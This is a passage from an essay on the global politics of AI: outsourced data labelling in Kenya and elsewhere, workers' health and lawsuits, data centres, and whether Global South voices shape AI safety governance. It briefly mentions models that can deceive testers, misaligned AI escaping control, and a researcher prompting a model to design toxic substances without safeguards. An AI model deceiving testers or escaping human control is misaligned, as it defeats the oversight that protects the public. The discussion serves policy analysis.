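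In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of which OpenAI's own codes marked as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. When managers explained that they no longer wanted to expose staff to such material, one worker recalled, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Anyone who thinks companies should simply stop buying this work has to address that loss of income. Higher pay, shorter exposure and proper counselling would have served the workers better than cancellation did.

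### The labels made a chatbot safer

OpenAI needed the labels because its earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Cleaning the training text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI instead used labelled examples to train a second system to recognise abusive text. That system could check ChatGPT's replies before users saw them and help remove abusive passages from the training data for later models.

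The case matters to a critique of safety because ChatGPT's users were safer while the labellers bore much of the harm and had no say in how OpenAI divided the two. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that the filter protected an enormous number of people while harming a few dozen, but this does not justify the wage. OpenAI says it paid about $150,000 in all, which at $12.50 an hour would have bought some 12,000 hours of work. Doubling the take-home pay of everyone involved would have cost at most about $24,000. OpenAI could then expect to raise billions, so safety did not depend on paying the labellers so little.

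Some critics go further and hold the donors who fund AI safety responsible for the industry's labour practices. One of them, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in September 2021, two months before the labelling began. It is fair to ask board members what the company knew about its suppliers, but nobody has shown that the board discussed a contract of this size or that the grant paid for it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the filter, since few businesses would buy a chatbot that insulted their customers.

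Donors are more clearly responsible for data work they pay for. Redwood Research, a safety organisation funded largely by Open Philanthropy, used contractors in 2021 and 2022 to label story passages in which somebody gets hurt, as part of an experiment on making models more reliable. A funder of such research can ask what the contractors earn and what they have to read, and can refuse to pay for the project if either is unacceptable. It has no such control over Meta's or Google's contracts.

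### Who does data work, and what else they could earn

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million, but that covers online gig workers of all kinds. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give a figure of 163 million that also includes freelance designers, programmers and consultants. They cite International Labour Organization estimates that online freelancers earn an average of $7.60 an hour and data workers $3.30.

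Casilli and colleagues' main contribution is a comparison of data workers in four countries, based on questionnaires and interviews from 2018 to 2023.

| Country | Questionnaires | Who does the work | How they depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 | Two thirds men; over half have degrees | Main income for three quarters |
| Brazil | 477 | Almost two thirds women; schooling varies widely | Only income for about one third |
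| Madagascar | 296 | Over two thirds men; three quarters have degrees | Usually a full-time job with a local company |
| France | 909 | Mostly women, often with children; two in five have degrees | Extra income for over two thirds |

In Venezuela, inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, and foreign platforms paid in hard currency, so even their worst-paid tasks compared well with local work. Educated people often worked full time on these tasks, sometimes starting very early to match American business hours, and a power cut could make them lose a task and the money for it. In Madagascar, most employees had better wages and social protection than people in informal work. They still found their pay low for the cost of living in the capital, and about half of it depended on meeting targets. Their French clients kept tight control and left few management jobs for local people, so workers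 who stopped labelling images typically moved sideways to moderating content.

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) adds a survey of 220 workers in Argentina and finds a similar mix of good education and economic hardship. The French results complicate a simple contrast between North and South, since more than a fifth of the French workers lived below the poverty line and the French group was the most isolated of the four. AI companies look for people with few good alternatives and find them in rich countries too, but in Venezuela a crisis had put most of the country in that position.

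Casilli and colleagues think the supply chains resemble colonial ones. French companies buy data work from French-speaking Africa, and American companies buy it from Latin America and the Philippines. But they write that these dependencies are "not straightforward reproductions" of older domination, and they point to newer links between Africa and China that colonial history does not explain. Their evidence supports the claim that bargaining power is unequal much better than the claim that data work makes these countries poorer.

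David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of MIT and a colleague ran a randomised trial of Sama's own programme in Nairobi, which provides some of the best evidence for the defence. They reported in 2021 that people offered training and a referral for a job at Sama were less often unemployed some years later, and earned considerably more, than people offered neither. The trial took place before the OpenAI contracts and did not measure the harm of reading abusive text, but its results make it hard to argue that people in Nairobi would be better off without the industry.

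A job can be better than the alternatives and still pay unfairly. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which India's Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, the German government's development agency, notes that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. Prices in Kenya are well under half of American prices, so the gap in what these wages can buy is smaller, but it is still large. Employers can maintain this gap because Kenyan workers cannot take the American jobs and can usually be replaced by workers in another country if they ask for more.

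GIZ also found that some Kenyan employers set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits. Moderators may have to reach 98 or 99 per cent accuracy or risk losing bonuses worth 50 to 70 per cent of their pay. In the Philippines, whole teams can lose days off because one member misses a target. Non-disclosure agreements discourage people from complaining. These findings come from consultations, interviews and earlier investigations, which show that these practices occur but not how common they are.

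Some people in the industry wait for work that never comes. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 advertisements that Mindrift, which recruits people to train AI, posted between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Mindrift described the positions as "gigs" and did not guarantee any work, and many recruits went weeks or months without tasks.

### What the work does to people's health

Most of the evidence on workers' health is about content moderators, who decide whether posts should stay on a platform. Their work is similar to what Sama's labellers did for OpenAI, but Ryan (2026) points out in *Trauma behind the algorithm* that psychologists have studied labellers much less.

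Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, most of them in Asia. About 24 per cent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. People who saw distressing material every day were significantly worse off than those who saw it less often. An earlier anonymous survey found 35 per cent in moderate to severe distress, but traumatised people may have been more likely to answer it. Spence and DeMarco reached about 80 per cent of the company's moderators, so their lower figures are probably more reliable for that company.

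They also found that half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Moderation is evidently bearable in some workplaces, and a great deal depends on the employer and the kind of material. Workers who worried that the company's counselling was not confidential were more distressed, a problem employers could fix fairly cheaply.

The harm reported in Kenya is much worse. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Nairobi filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had assessed 144 of them. He diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 and considered most cases severe. The moderators were suing their former employer and had volunteered for assessment, so we can't infer much from this rate about moderators in general. Even so, with this many diagnoses,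 the work very likely contributed to at least some of them.

### Courts, unions and a government that wants the jobs

Sama had employed these moderators to review posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Nothias describes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* how they took both companies to court. Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, sued in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. After the moderation centre closed in 2023, more than 180 of his former colleagues also sued. They claimed that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

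Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it was not based in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. Kenyan judges rejected this argument. One called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators had used Facebook's own software, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. By then Motaung had waited almost four years, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

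The same month showed how much these jobs depend on one customer. In February 2026, Sama employees had told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it of people undressing or having sex. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*, Meta ended the contract within two months, and Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Whatever Meta's reason was, other data workers will have noticed that the layoffs came after employees talked to the press.

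Kenya's government has an interest in keeping such customers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* describes a petition by 35 workers against a bill before parliament. The workers say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also say the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

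If the petitioners' account is right, foreign companies told a sovereign state what its labour law should be and what it would lose by refusing. That would be closer to what Nkrumah called neocolonialism than anything EA's donors have done in Kenya. Yet Kenyan judges have ruled against Meta several times, so outside control is at most partial. Governments in rich countries also rewrite laws to attract investors, though they can usually manage without any one of them.

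Workers have begun to organise. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union, which want fair pay, clear contracts and psychological support. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, by Omelo and Nyarianya, reports that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, demanded compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. A union in one country can raise pay only until the work moves elsewhere, so rules that apply to the companies buying the work, wherever they buy it, would probably help workers more.

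### Karen Hao's empires

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao brings data work, data centres and the beliefs of AI's leaders into a single argument. She compares the leading AI companies to empires in four respects. She argues that they take resources that are not theirs, such as artists' work and people's data, and use cheap labour around the world. They also control knowledge about their own products by hiring many of the researchers who might criticise them. They justify all this as a civilising mission, in which a good empire must be strong enough to beat an evil one. Hao grants that they do not use the violence of the older empires.

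Hao's argument resembles Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism, but she did much more reporting. In Venezuela, for example, she found that labelling companies recruited heavily as the economy collapsed, then cut pay after many people had come to depend on them. This is better evidence of extraction than a low wage alone because it shows why the workers had to accept worse terms.

Hao also reports on people who live near data centre sites and mines. Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, that could draw up to 169 litres of water a second during a long drought. It proposed another in Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 left the capital with salty tap water. That data centre would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. In the Atacama Desert, Hao met Indigenous people who have lived with copper and lithium mining for decades. Data centres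 use both metals but account for only a small part of demand.

The book's most striking figure on water was wrong. Hao wrote that the centre in Cerrillos could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's population. In November 2025 Andy Masley, who ran an EA group in Washington, showed that the comparison had confused litres with cubic metres, and Hao accepted the correction. At its permitted maximum, the centre would have used about 14.6 million litres a day, or 166 litres for each of some 88,000 residents, which is roughly what they use at home. That is a good reason to object to the plan during a drought, but it would not have emptied the city's reservoirs.

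Residents objected in both countries, with some success. A Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. It made a similar change to its plan in Uruguay. Air cooling saves water but usually needs more electricity, so some environmental harm remains. Even so, residents forced one of the world's richest companies to change its plans, which the subjects of an empire could seldom do.

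The South does not bear most of these burdens either. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the United States used 45 per cent of data centres' electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent. Those places are therefore home to the people who live near most data centres and who breathe the pollution from the power stations that supply them. Poorer countries are more exposed to the mining, the electronic waste and the warming, and get less of the tax revenue.

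### Where computing power, use and income are concentrated

Computing power is far more concentrated than data work. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used data up to March 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of large AI computing clusters and China 15 per cent. Their data covered only part of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations rent for AI work.

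A country without its own computing power can rent it, much as most countries buy aircraft they do not build. But the supplier sets the price and can cut off access, by choice or on its government's orders. This dependence is the part of the industry that most resembles Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that poorer countries would have to bargain with America or China.

AI use is spread much more evenly. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Both figures had risen since the first half of the year, but the North's rose faster. Microsoft sells these tools, and its estimate relies on data from its own products. Economists at OpenAI and Harvard found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries,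 where it started from a low base, as in the highest-income ones.

Income from AI is harder to locate, because companies seldom report what they earn from it in each country. Investment gives a rough idea of where owners expect the profits. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated the same year that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

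These figures show that ownership, and probably income, is very unequally distributed, but inequality is not by itself evidence of extraction. The charge of extraction rests mainly on data taken without consent and on low-paid labour, and neither accounts for more than a fraction of the companies' value. Critics have a stronger case about dependence, which would be a problem even if every price were fair.

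### Measured benefits

People in poorer countries also gain from using AI, and researchers have started to measure how much. In one of the best studies, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. Penda published the study in 2025 with OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, so the benefit to health remains unproved.

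World Bank researchers ran a randomised trial in Edo State, Nigeria, in 2024. Secondary school students attended after-school sessions for six weeks and used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the programme, a large effect for such a short time. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain must have come from the additional teaching time. The trial cannot separate that from the chatbot's contribution.

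There is less evidence on farming. In 2025 India's government sent monsoon forecasts, made partly with AI models, to about 38 million farmers. Knowing when the rain will come helps farmers decide when to sow and can save them from buying seed twice. So far the number of farmers reached is much better established than the effect on their harvests.

These results weaken the claim that all the gains stay in the North. But a better diagnosis for a patient in one part of Nairobi does not help a labeller in another part who cannot sleep. An effective altruist who adds up benefits and harms may well find that the patient's gain outweighs the labeller's suffering. Critics who care about who is harmed can accept that conclusion and still want OpenAI to pay the labeller properly.

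### Why the South is often more hopeful

People in poorer countries often think better of AI than people in rich ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 40 per cent agreed in Canada and 39 per cent in the United States. Critics who speak for the Global South should take this seriously, because many people there apparently want more AI.

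Ipsos interviews people online, however, and warns that its respondents in countries such as Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. The Pew Research Center, which used nationally representative samples in 25 countries in 2025, found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Some of the optimism may fade as people learn more about AI, as optimism about social media did. The optimism may also be well founded, since a free chatbot is worth more to someone who cannot afford a doctor or a tutor.

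Neither survey included a question on whether people accepted the terms on which companies hire data workers or build data centres. Kenyans who are hopeful about AI may also want Meta to face lawsuits in Kenyan courts.

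## From 2023: who decides which AI dangers count

While data workers in Nairobi were suing Meta, governments began to decide which dangers of AI deserved their attention. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose both the guests and the subject. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included poorer countries such as Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only ones from Africa.

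### Summits and safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and by late 2024 ten such bodies had formed an international network. Kenya is the only African member, and India does not belong. Later hosts changed the focus of the AI summits. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India, the first host from the Global South, held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was only one of the Indian summit's seven themes. Hosts clearly influence the agenda, but the change did not come only from the Global South, since France had already dropped "safety" from the title.

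African governments also tend to put development first. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy stressed development heavily, while six of the thirteen national strategies gave little attention to safety. Governments that discussed safety mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and said little about AI concentrating power or escaping human control.

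Speeches and strategies show what governments choose to say in public, which may differ from what they do. Still, the pattern complicates the charge of exclusion, because more African seats at a summit will not put neglected dangers on the agenda if the governments that fill them came mainly for investment. Iluobe and Selvan think scarce resources explain part of the pattern, and they add that large technology companies influence what governments prioritize.

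In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) describes a safety session there on making national rules compatible. Scientists warned that advanced models can deceive people, but most governments from the Global South wanted to discuss power and capacity. A delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that evidence about AI risks will be concentrated where AI infrastructure is. Far more countries could speak in Geneva than at Bletchley Park, but the session was run on the assumption that they agreed on what safety was.

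### What Kenya did in the joint tests

The network of institutes has published three joint tests of AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did. The paper distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control over the computers, money and model access the test needs. An evaluator with only design authority can devise a good test but depends on someone else to run it.

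In a multilingual test in February 2025, Kenyan staff annotated and analysed the models' answers in Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the annotation guide. In July the network tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and Kenya built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenyan researchers therefore got dangers that matter in their country into an international safety test. But the published records do not show Kenya running any models. Singapore and Britain led the work, and four other institutes contributed substantially to the design. Of those four, only Kenya did not also run models.

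Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs. It translated, annotated and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did in Kiswahili. Since a rich country held almost the same position, poverty or a colonial past can't fully explain Kenya's role, and the records do not show whether either country chose it. In the test of agents, the scoring software was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network to check Telugu and Hindi, and Kenya could check Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

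Adan and colleagues found a clearer case of exclusion outside the network. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten people from African institutions received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but none designed the study or analysed the results. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware does not explain the division of labour.

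### Dangers in the model and dangers in its use

Shamira Ahmed made a broader charge of exclusion in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (2024). White saviourism means treating Westerners as other people's rescuers while ignoring what those people want and can do for themselves. Ahmed sees it in the export of Western AI rules as "golden standards". A country that copies rules written for the European Union may need foreign experts to make them work, and gets less practice at writing its own.

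Ahmed's most specific criticism is that donors help members of a privileged minority in South Africa to present themselves abroad as the voices of African people. Ahmed argues that these spokespeople have little reason to challenge arrangements that benefit them. Ahmed names no person, organisation or grant, so readers cannot check how common this is. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that every African at a summit represents the people most at risk. Ahmed wants donors to pay for local research and joint rule-making, and wants governance to make room for more than one ethical tradition.

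Orembo is more precise about what the current agenda leaves out. She works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use it. Deceiving testers or helping to make a biological weapon is a model risk. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. If a company discloses a flaw, working courts and a strong press may force it to act. Where those institutions are weak, disclosure may change nothing, so a model that passes every safety test can still do serious harm there.

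Some harms belong in both categories. A United Nations scientific panel reported that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Poor health services make such an error more dangerous, but the error is in the model, and a tester who knows the language could find it before release. Safety institutes should therefore test many more languages. They can help less with credit scoring, which financial regulators understand better. Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention. She proposes a safety institute run through the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford a good one alone.

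*Whose Safety?* reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm in the AI safety literature it reviewed. Many researchers who study racial bias publish under fairness or ethics, so a review of safety papers would miss their work. The finding still matters if officials who write safety policy read only safety papers.

### Whose values a model learns

In 2020, Mohamed and colleagues asked whose values a safe system would follow. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), by the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, examines how companies answered. Alignment here means training a language model to behave according to certain values. Varshney argues that it becomes colonial when a company treats its own morality as correct for everyone.

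Varshney makes three charges. Companies that sell access to a closed model control its inner settings, so customers can adjust its behaviour only within the company's limits. These companies also start from Western moral theories that look for universal rules, and they require workers who rate the model's answers to apply the company's values instead of their own. Anthropic's written constitution for its model Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Varshney considers another example of Western universalism. Finally, current methods need explicit instructions, whereas many societies teach right and wrong through stories, sculpture or dance.

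Varshney's alternative has four requirements:

- Developers can retrain a model to fit their users' values and local law.
- Values come from the communities that will use the model.
- The method can learn from moral knowledge that nobody has written down as commands.
- Local developers can afford the whole process.

Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, has done part of this. It started with Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) Meta had released. It trained the model further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili and taught it to answer questions about health and farming. Such work is much cheaper with techniques that train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

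Varshney draws the moral content from Hindu philosophy, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a doctor who believes in telling the truth may still lie to protect a patient from shock. A model built on this idea would learn from a particular community's stories and judgements, and could behave differently in another community.

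But a community does not have a single set of values, and its most powerful members may decide which ones the model learns. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and admits that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify vigilantism against Muslims. For a Dalit or a Muslim, a universal standard of human rights may be the best protection. Varshney wants communities to argue about values but proposes no protection for people who lose the argument.

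A second problem with openness is that anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. Varshney cites the view that open models add negligible risk and calls the case for tighter control paternalistic. This position was easier to defend in 2023, when models were far less capable. Some of the evidence against it comes from Africa. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI prompted Moremi Bio to design toxic substances without safeguards, and the results convinced him that the world was not taking the danger seriously enough.

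### What African researchers propose

Akogo described his experiment in September 2025 at a discussion of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper presented by Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance. The agenda sorts the dangers of AI in Africa into three groups. Malicious use covers cybercrime, weapons and election manipulation. Malfunction covers systems that work badly for African users because developers trained them mostly on American and European data. Systemic risks include job losses and the carbon emissions from large models. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, the agenda found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured.

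The plan calls for an African safety institute, policies that put human rights first, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Scott Timcke, who works with Orembo at Research ICT Africa, told the meeting that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," but he and Akogo also wanted more work on severe misuse. Participants also heard that Africa had no dedicated safety institute, although Kenya had by then joined the network. Adan and colleagues write that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

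A group of mostly African researchers then worked out what to test for. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the definition of a severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's economy produces about $130 billion a year, so an AI disaster could destroy a year of its output without reaching the economic threshold. A loss of $200 billion would be about 150 per cent of Kenya's annual output but only 6 per cent of Britain's, and Britain could borrow to recover.

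Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of 5 per cent of a country's annual output, which comes to $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. They keep the threshold of thousands of deaths, so the change matters less for deadly disasters, because thousands of deaths in Kenya would already count. They identify a specific judgement that suited rich countries and that more African participation would probably have changed, which is better evidence of exclusion than a count of committee members.

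Two further conditions separate severe risks from other harms. One, amplification, is that the disaster would not have happened without the AI system. Suppose that a single model advises health workers in many African clinics and keeps mistaking a new infection for malaria, and that thousands of people die. The deaths meet this condition only if the staff would have recognised the outbreak without the model. The example is hypothetical, but in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

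The other condition is suddenness, because people can usually adapt better to a slow harm. Hundreds of deaths within a few weeks would qualify, but a thousand spread over ten years would not. Most of Orembo's examples would fail this test, since being shut out of credit or welfare usually harms people slowly. Ireri and colleagues say that such harms need different methods. African researchers, like researchers elsewhere, disagree about which dangers should come first.

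Like Singh and Vale, Ireri and colleagues consider vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard, so they want tests that reflect local conditions. Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of 1955 to 1966, which used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services could not treat existing cases while money went to spraying. AI systems will operate in similar conditions. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what it needs for universal care.

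Ireri and colleagues expect unfamiliar conditions in Africa to expose faults that AI systems have everywhere. They do not claim that Africa has its own form of misalignment (when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend). If they are right, testing in Africa would also protect people in California, and AI companies have a selfish reason to pay for it.

### The South's own reasons to fear very capable AI

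In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Cecil Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that poorer countries should worry about future AI systems as well as present ones. They define highly capable AI as systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Only one of their six reasons for concern depends on a system escaping human control.

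The economic argument is that many poor countries have relied on cheap labour to compete, and could lose that advantage. Abungu and colleagues share Singh and Vale's concern about call-centre work, and add that better robots could let companies move factory jobs back home too. The countries that lose the work would then earn less from exports and have even less power to bargain with richer ones. This would be the kind of dependence Nkrumah described, but caused by foreigners no longer needing a country's workers.

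The second concern is war, because AI-guided weapons could let small, poorly trained groups carry out large attacks. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues argue that these groups could get such weapons even if they cannot build or afford them now, because foreign governments already arm factions in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and prices will probably fall as they did for drones.

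AI could also make dictatorships last longer. A ruler who wants to crush a protest currently needs soldiers and censors, who may refuse or change sides, but automated surveillance and weapons would make the ruler less dependent on them. Many countries in the Global South have recently experienced dictatorship, and their courts are too weak to restrain a new one.

The argument about manipulation depends on people in the South trusting AI more, which goes with their optimism about it. Abungu and colleagues add that lower levels of schooling make people easier to manipulate, but this claim is much less certain because they infer it from research on misinformation.

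They also expect powerful models to spread Western values. One study found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. Abungu and colleagues are less hopeful than Varshney about local retraining because they think it would do little to change a model's moral foundations.

The last reason is that misaligned AI could kill enormous numbers of people, possibly everyone. Abungu and colleagues consider mass deaths in the South especially unjust if the technology was built in the North and mainly benefited people there. Citing research on southern Africa, they add that extinction would violate the duty of care for future generations in the traditions of many Southern communities. Longtermists are therefore not alone in valuing future people, and critics cannot dismiss concern about extinction as purely Northern.

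Abungu and colleagues mostly show what could happen and give few probabilities, so they make a stronger case for preparing than for ranking one danger above another. They doubt that poorer countries could protect themselves by regulating AI only at home, because users can get around blocks and the relevant data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI and coalitions that can pressure companies and Western governments while the technology is still being built.

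### Groups that depend on grants

Some of these researchers have ties to the institutions that critics accuse of setting the agenda. Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA research programme, was also a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Aquila Hassan, another contributor, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Iluobe and Selvan, who want African governments to pay more attention to safety, thank people they met at an EA conference in London. These connections may explain how the researchers came to the subject, but they do not weaken the arguments about war or lost jobs. The two camps also overlap. Chinasa Okolo, who helped write the 2021 criticism of inclusion without power, also worked on the proposal for Africa-centric tests.

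Organisers have begun to form local groups. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the EA movement's forum, someone who builds AI tools for health care in Ibadan, Nigeria, describes joining an AI governance course run through AI Safety Nigeria. The post calls the field a Western conversation whose main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley, but proposes bringing more Africans into it. The course began in Britain with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded. Local organisers can add their own material, but they start with a list of important problems that others chose.

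A funder can influence what a group works on without censoring it or giving it orders. For example, a group in Lagos might have two project ideas, one on biological weapons and one on credit scoring. It expects an EA donor to prefer the first, so it seeks funding for that one, hires a biologist and builds a reputation in the field. Three years later, it may believe that biological weapons are its natural subject. The donor may never learn that the group had another idea.

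Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African evaluation projects gives some evidence of how much independence a grant allows. They rated only two projects as highly independent. One, Sunbird AI in Uganda, used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. The other, a South African study of sentiment in several languages, had no outside funding and relied on volunteers and modest equipment. Projects that ran on free credits from technology companies were only partly independent, because a company could withdraw the credits or decline to renew them.

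Philanthropic grants look better than company credits on this evidence, but partly because of how Adan and colleagues defined control. They counted grant money as the evaluator's own while the grant lasted. That is a fair way to measure whether a donor can interrupt a project, but it misses the influence a donor has before the award, when applicants decide what to propose. Hewlett is also not an EA funder. All twelve projects ran on temporary resources, which makes it hard to keep testing new models.

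EA-funded groups can probably choose their methods and conclusions freely, but their subjects much less freely if they have only one likely donor. To test this, a researcher would need to compare what African groups want to study with what they propose to donors and what donors accept. Funders could reduce the problem now by giving longer grants and leaving part of the money for work the group chooses later. Support from an African government would reduce dependence on foreign donors, but it could make research on that government's surveillance much harder.

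### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics believe talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The 2024 essay *Big bang, low bar* disagreed with the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* puts the critics' complaint in colonial terms. It quotes the charge that wealthy people in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it accepts that existential risk deserves some attention.

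The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm depends on several steps, some of which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out. The talk must first have some effect, such as attracting investment to AI or making technology executives more prominent, and that effect must then draw attention away from present harm. Either step could fail. Investors may put money into AI because they expect profits, and companies often discuss present harms that threaten their reputation.

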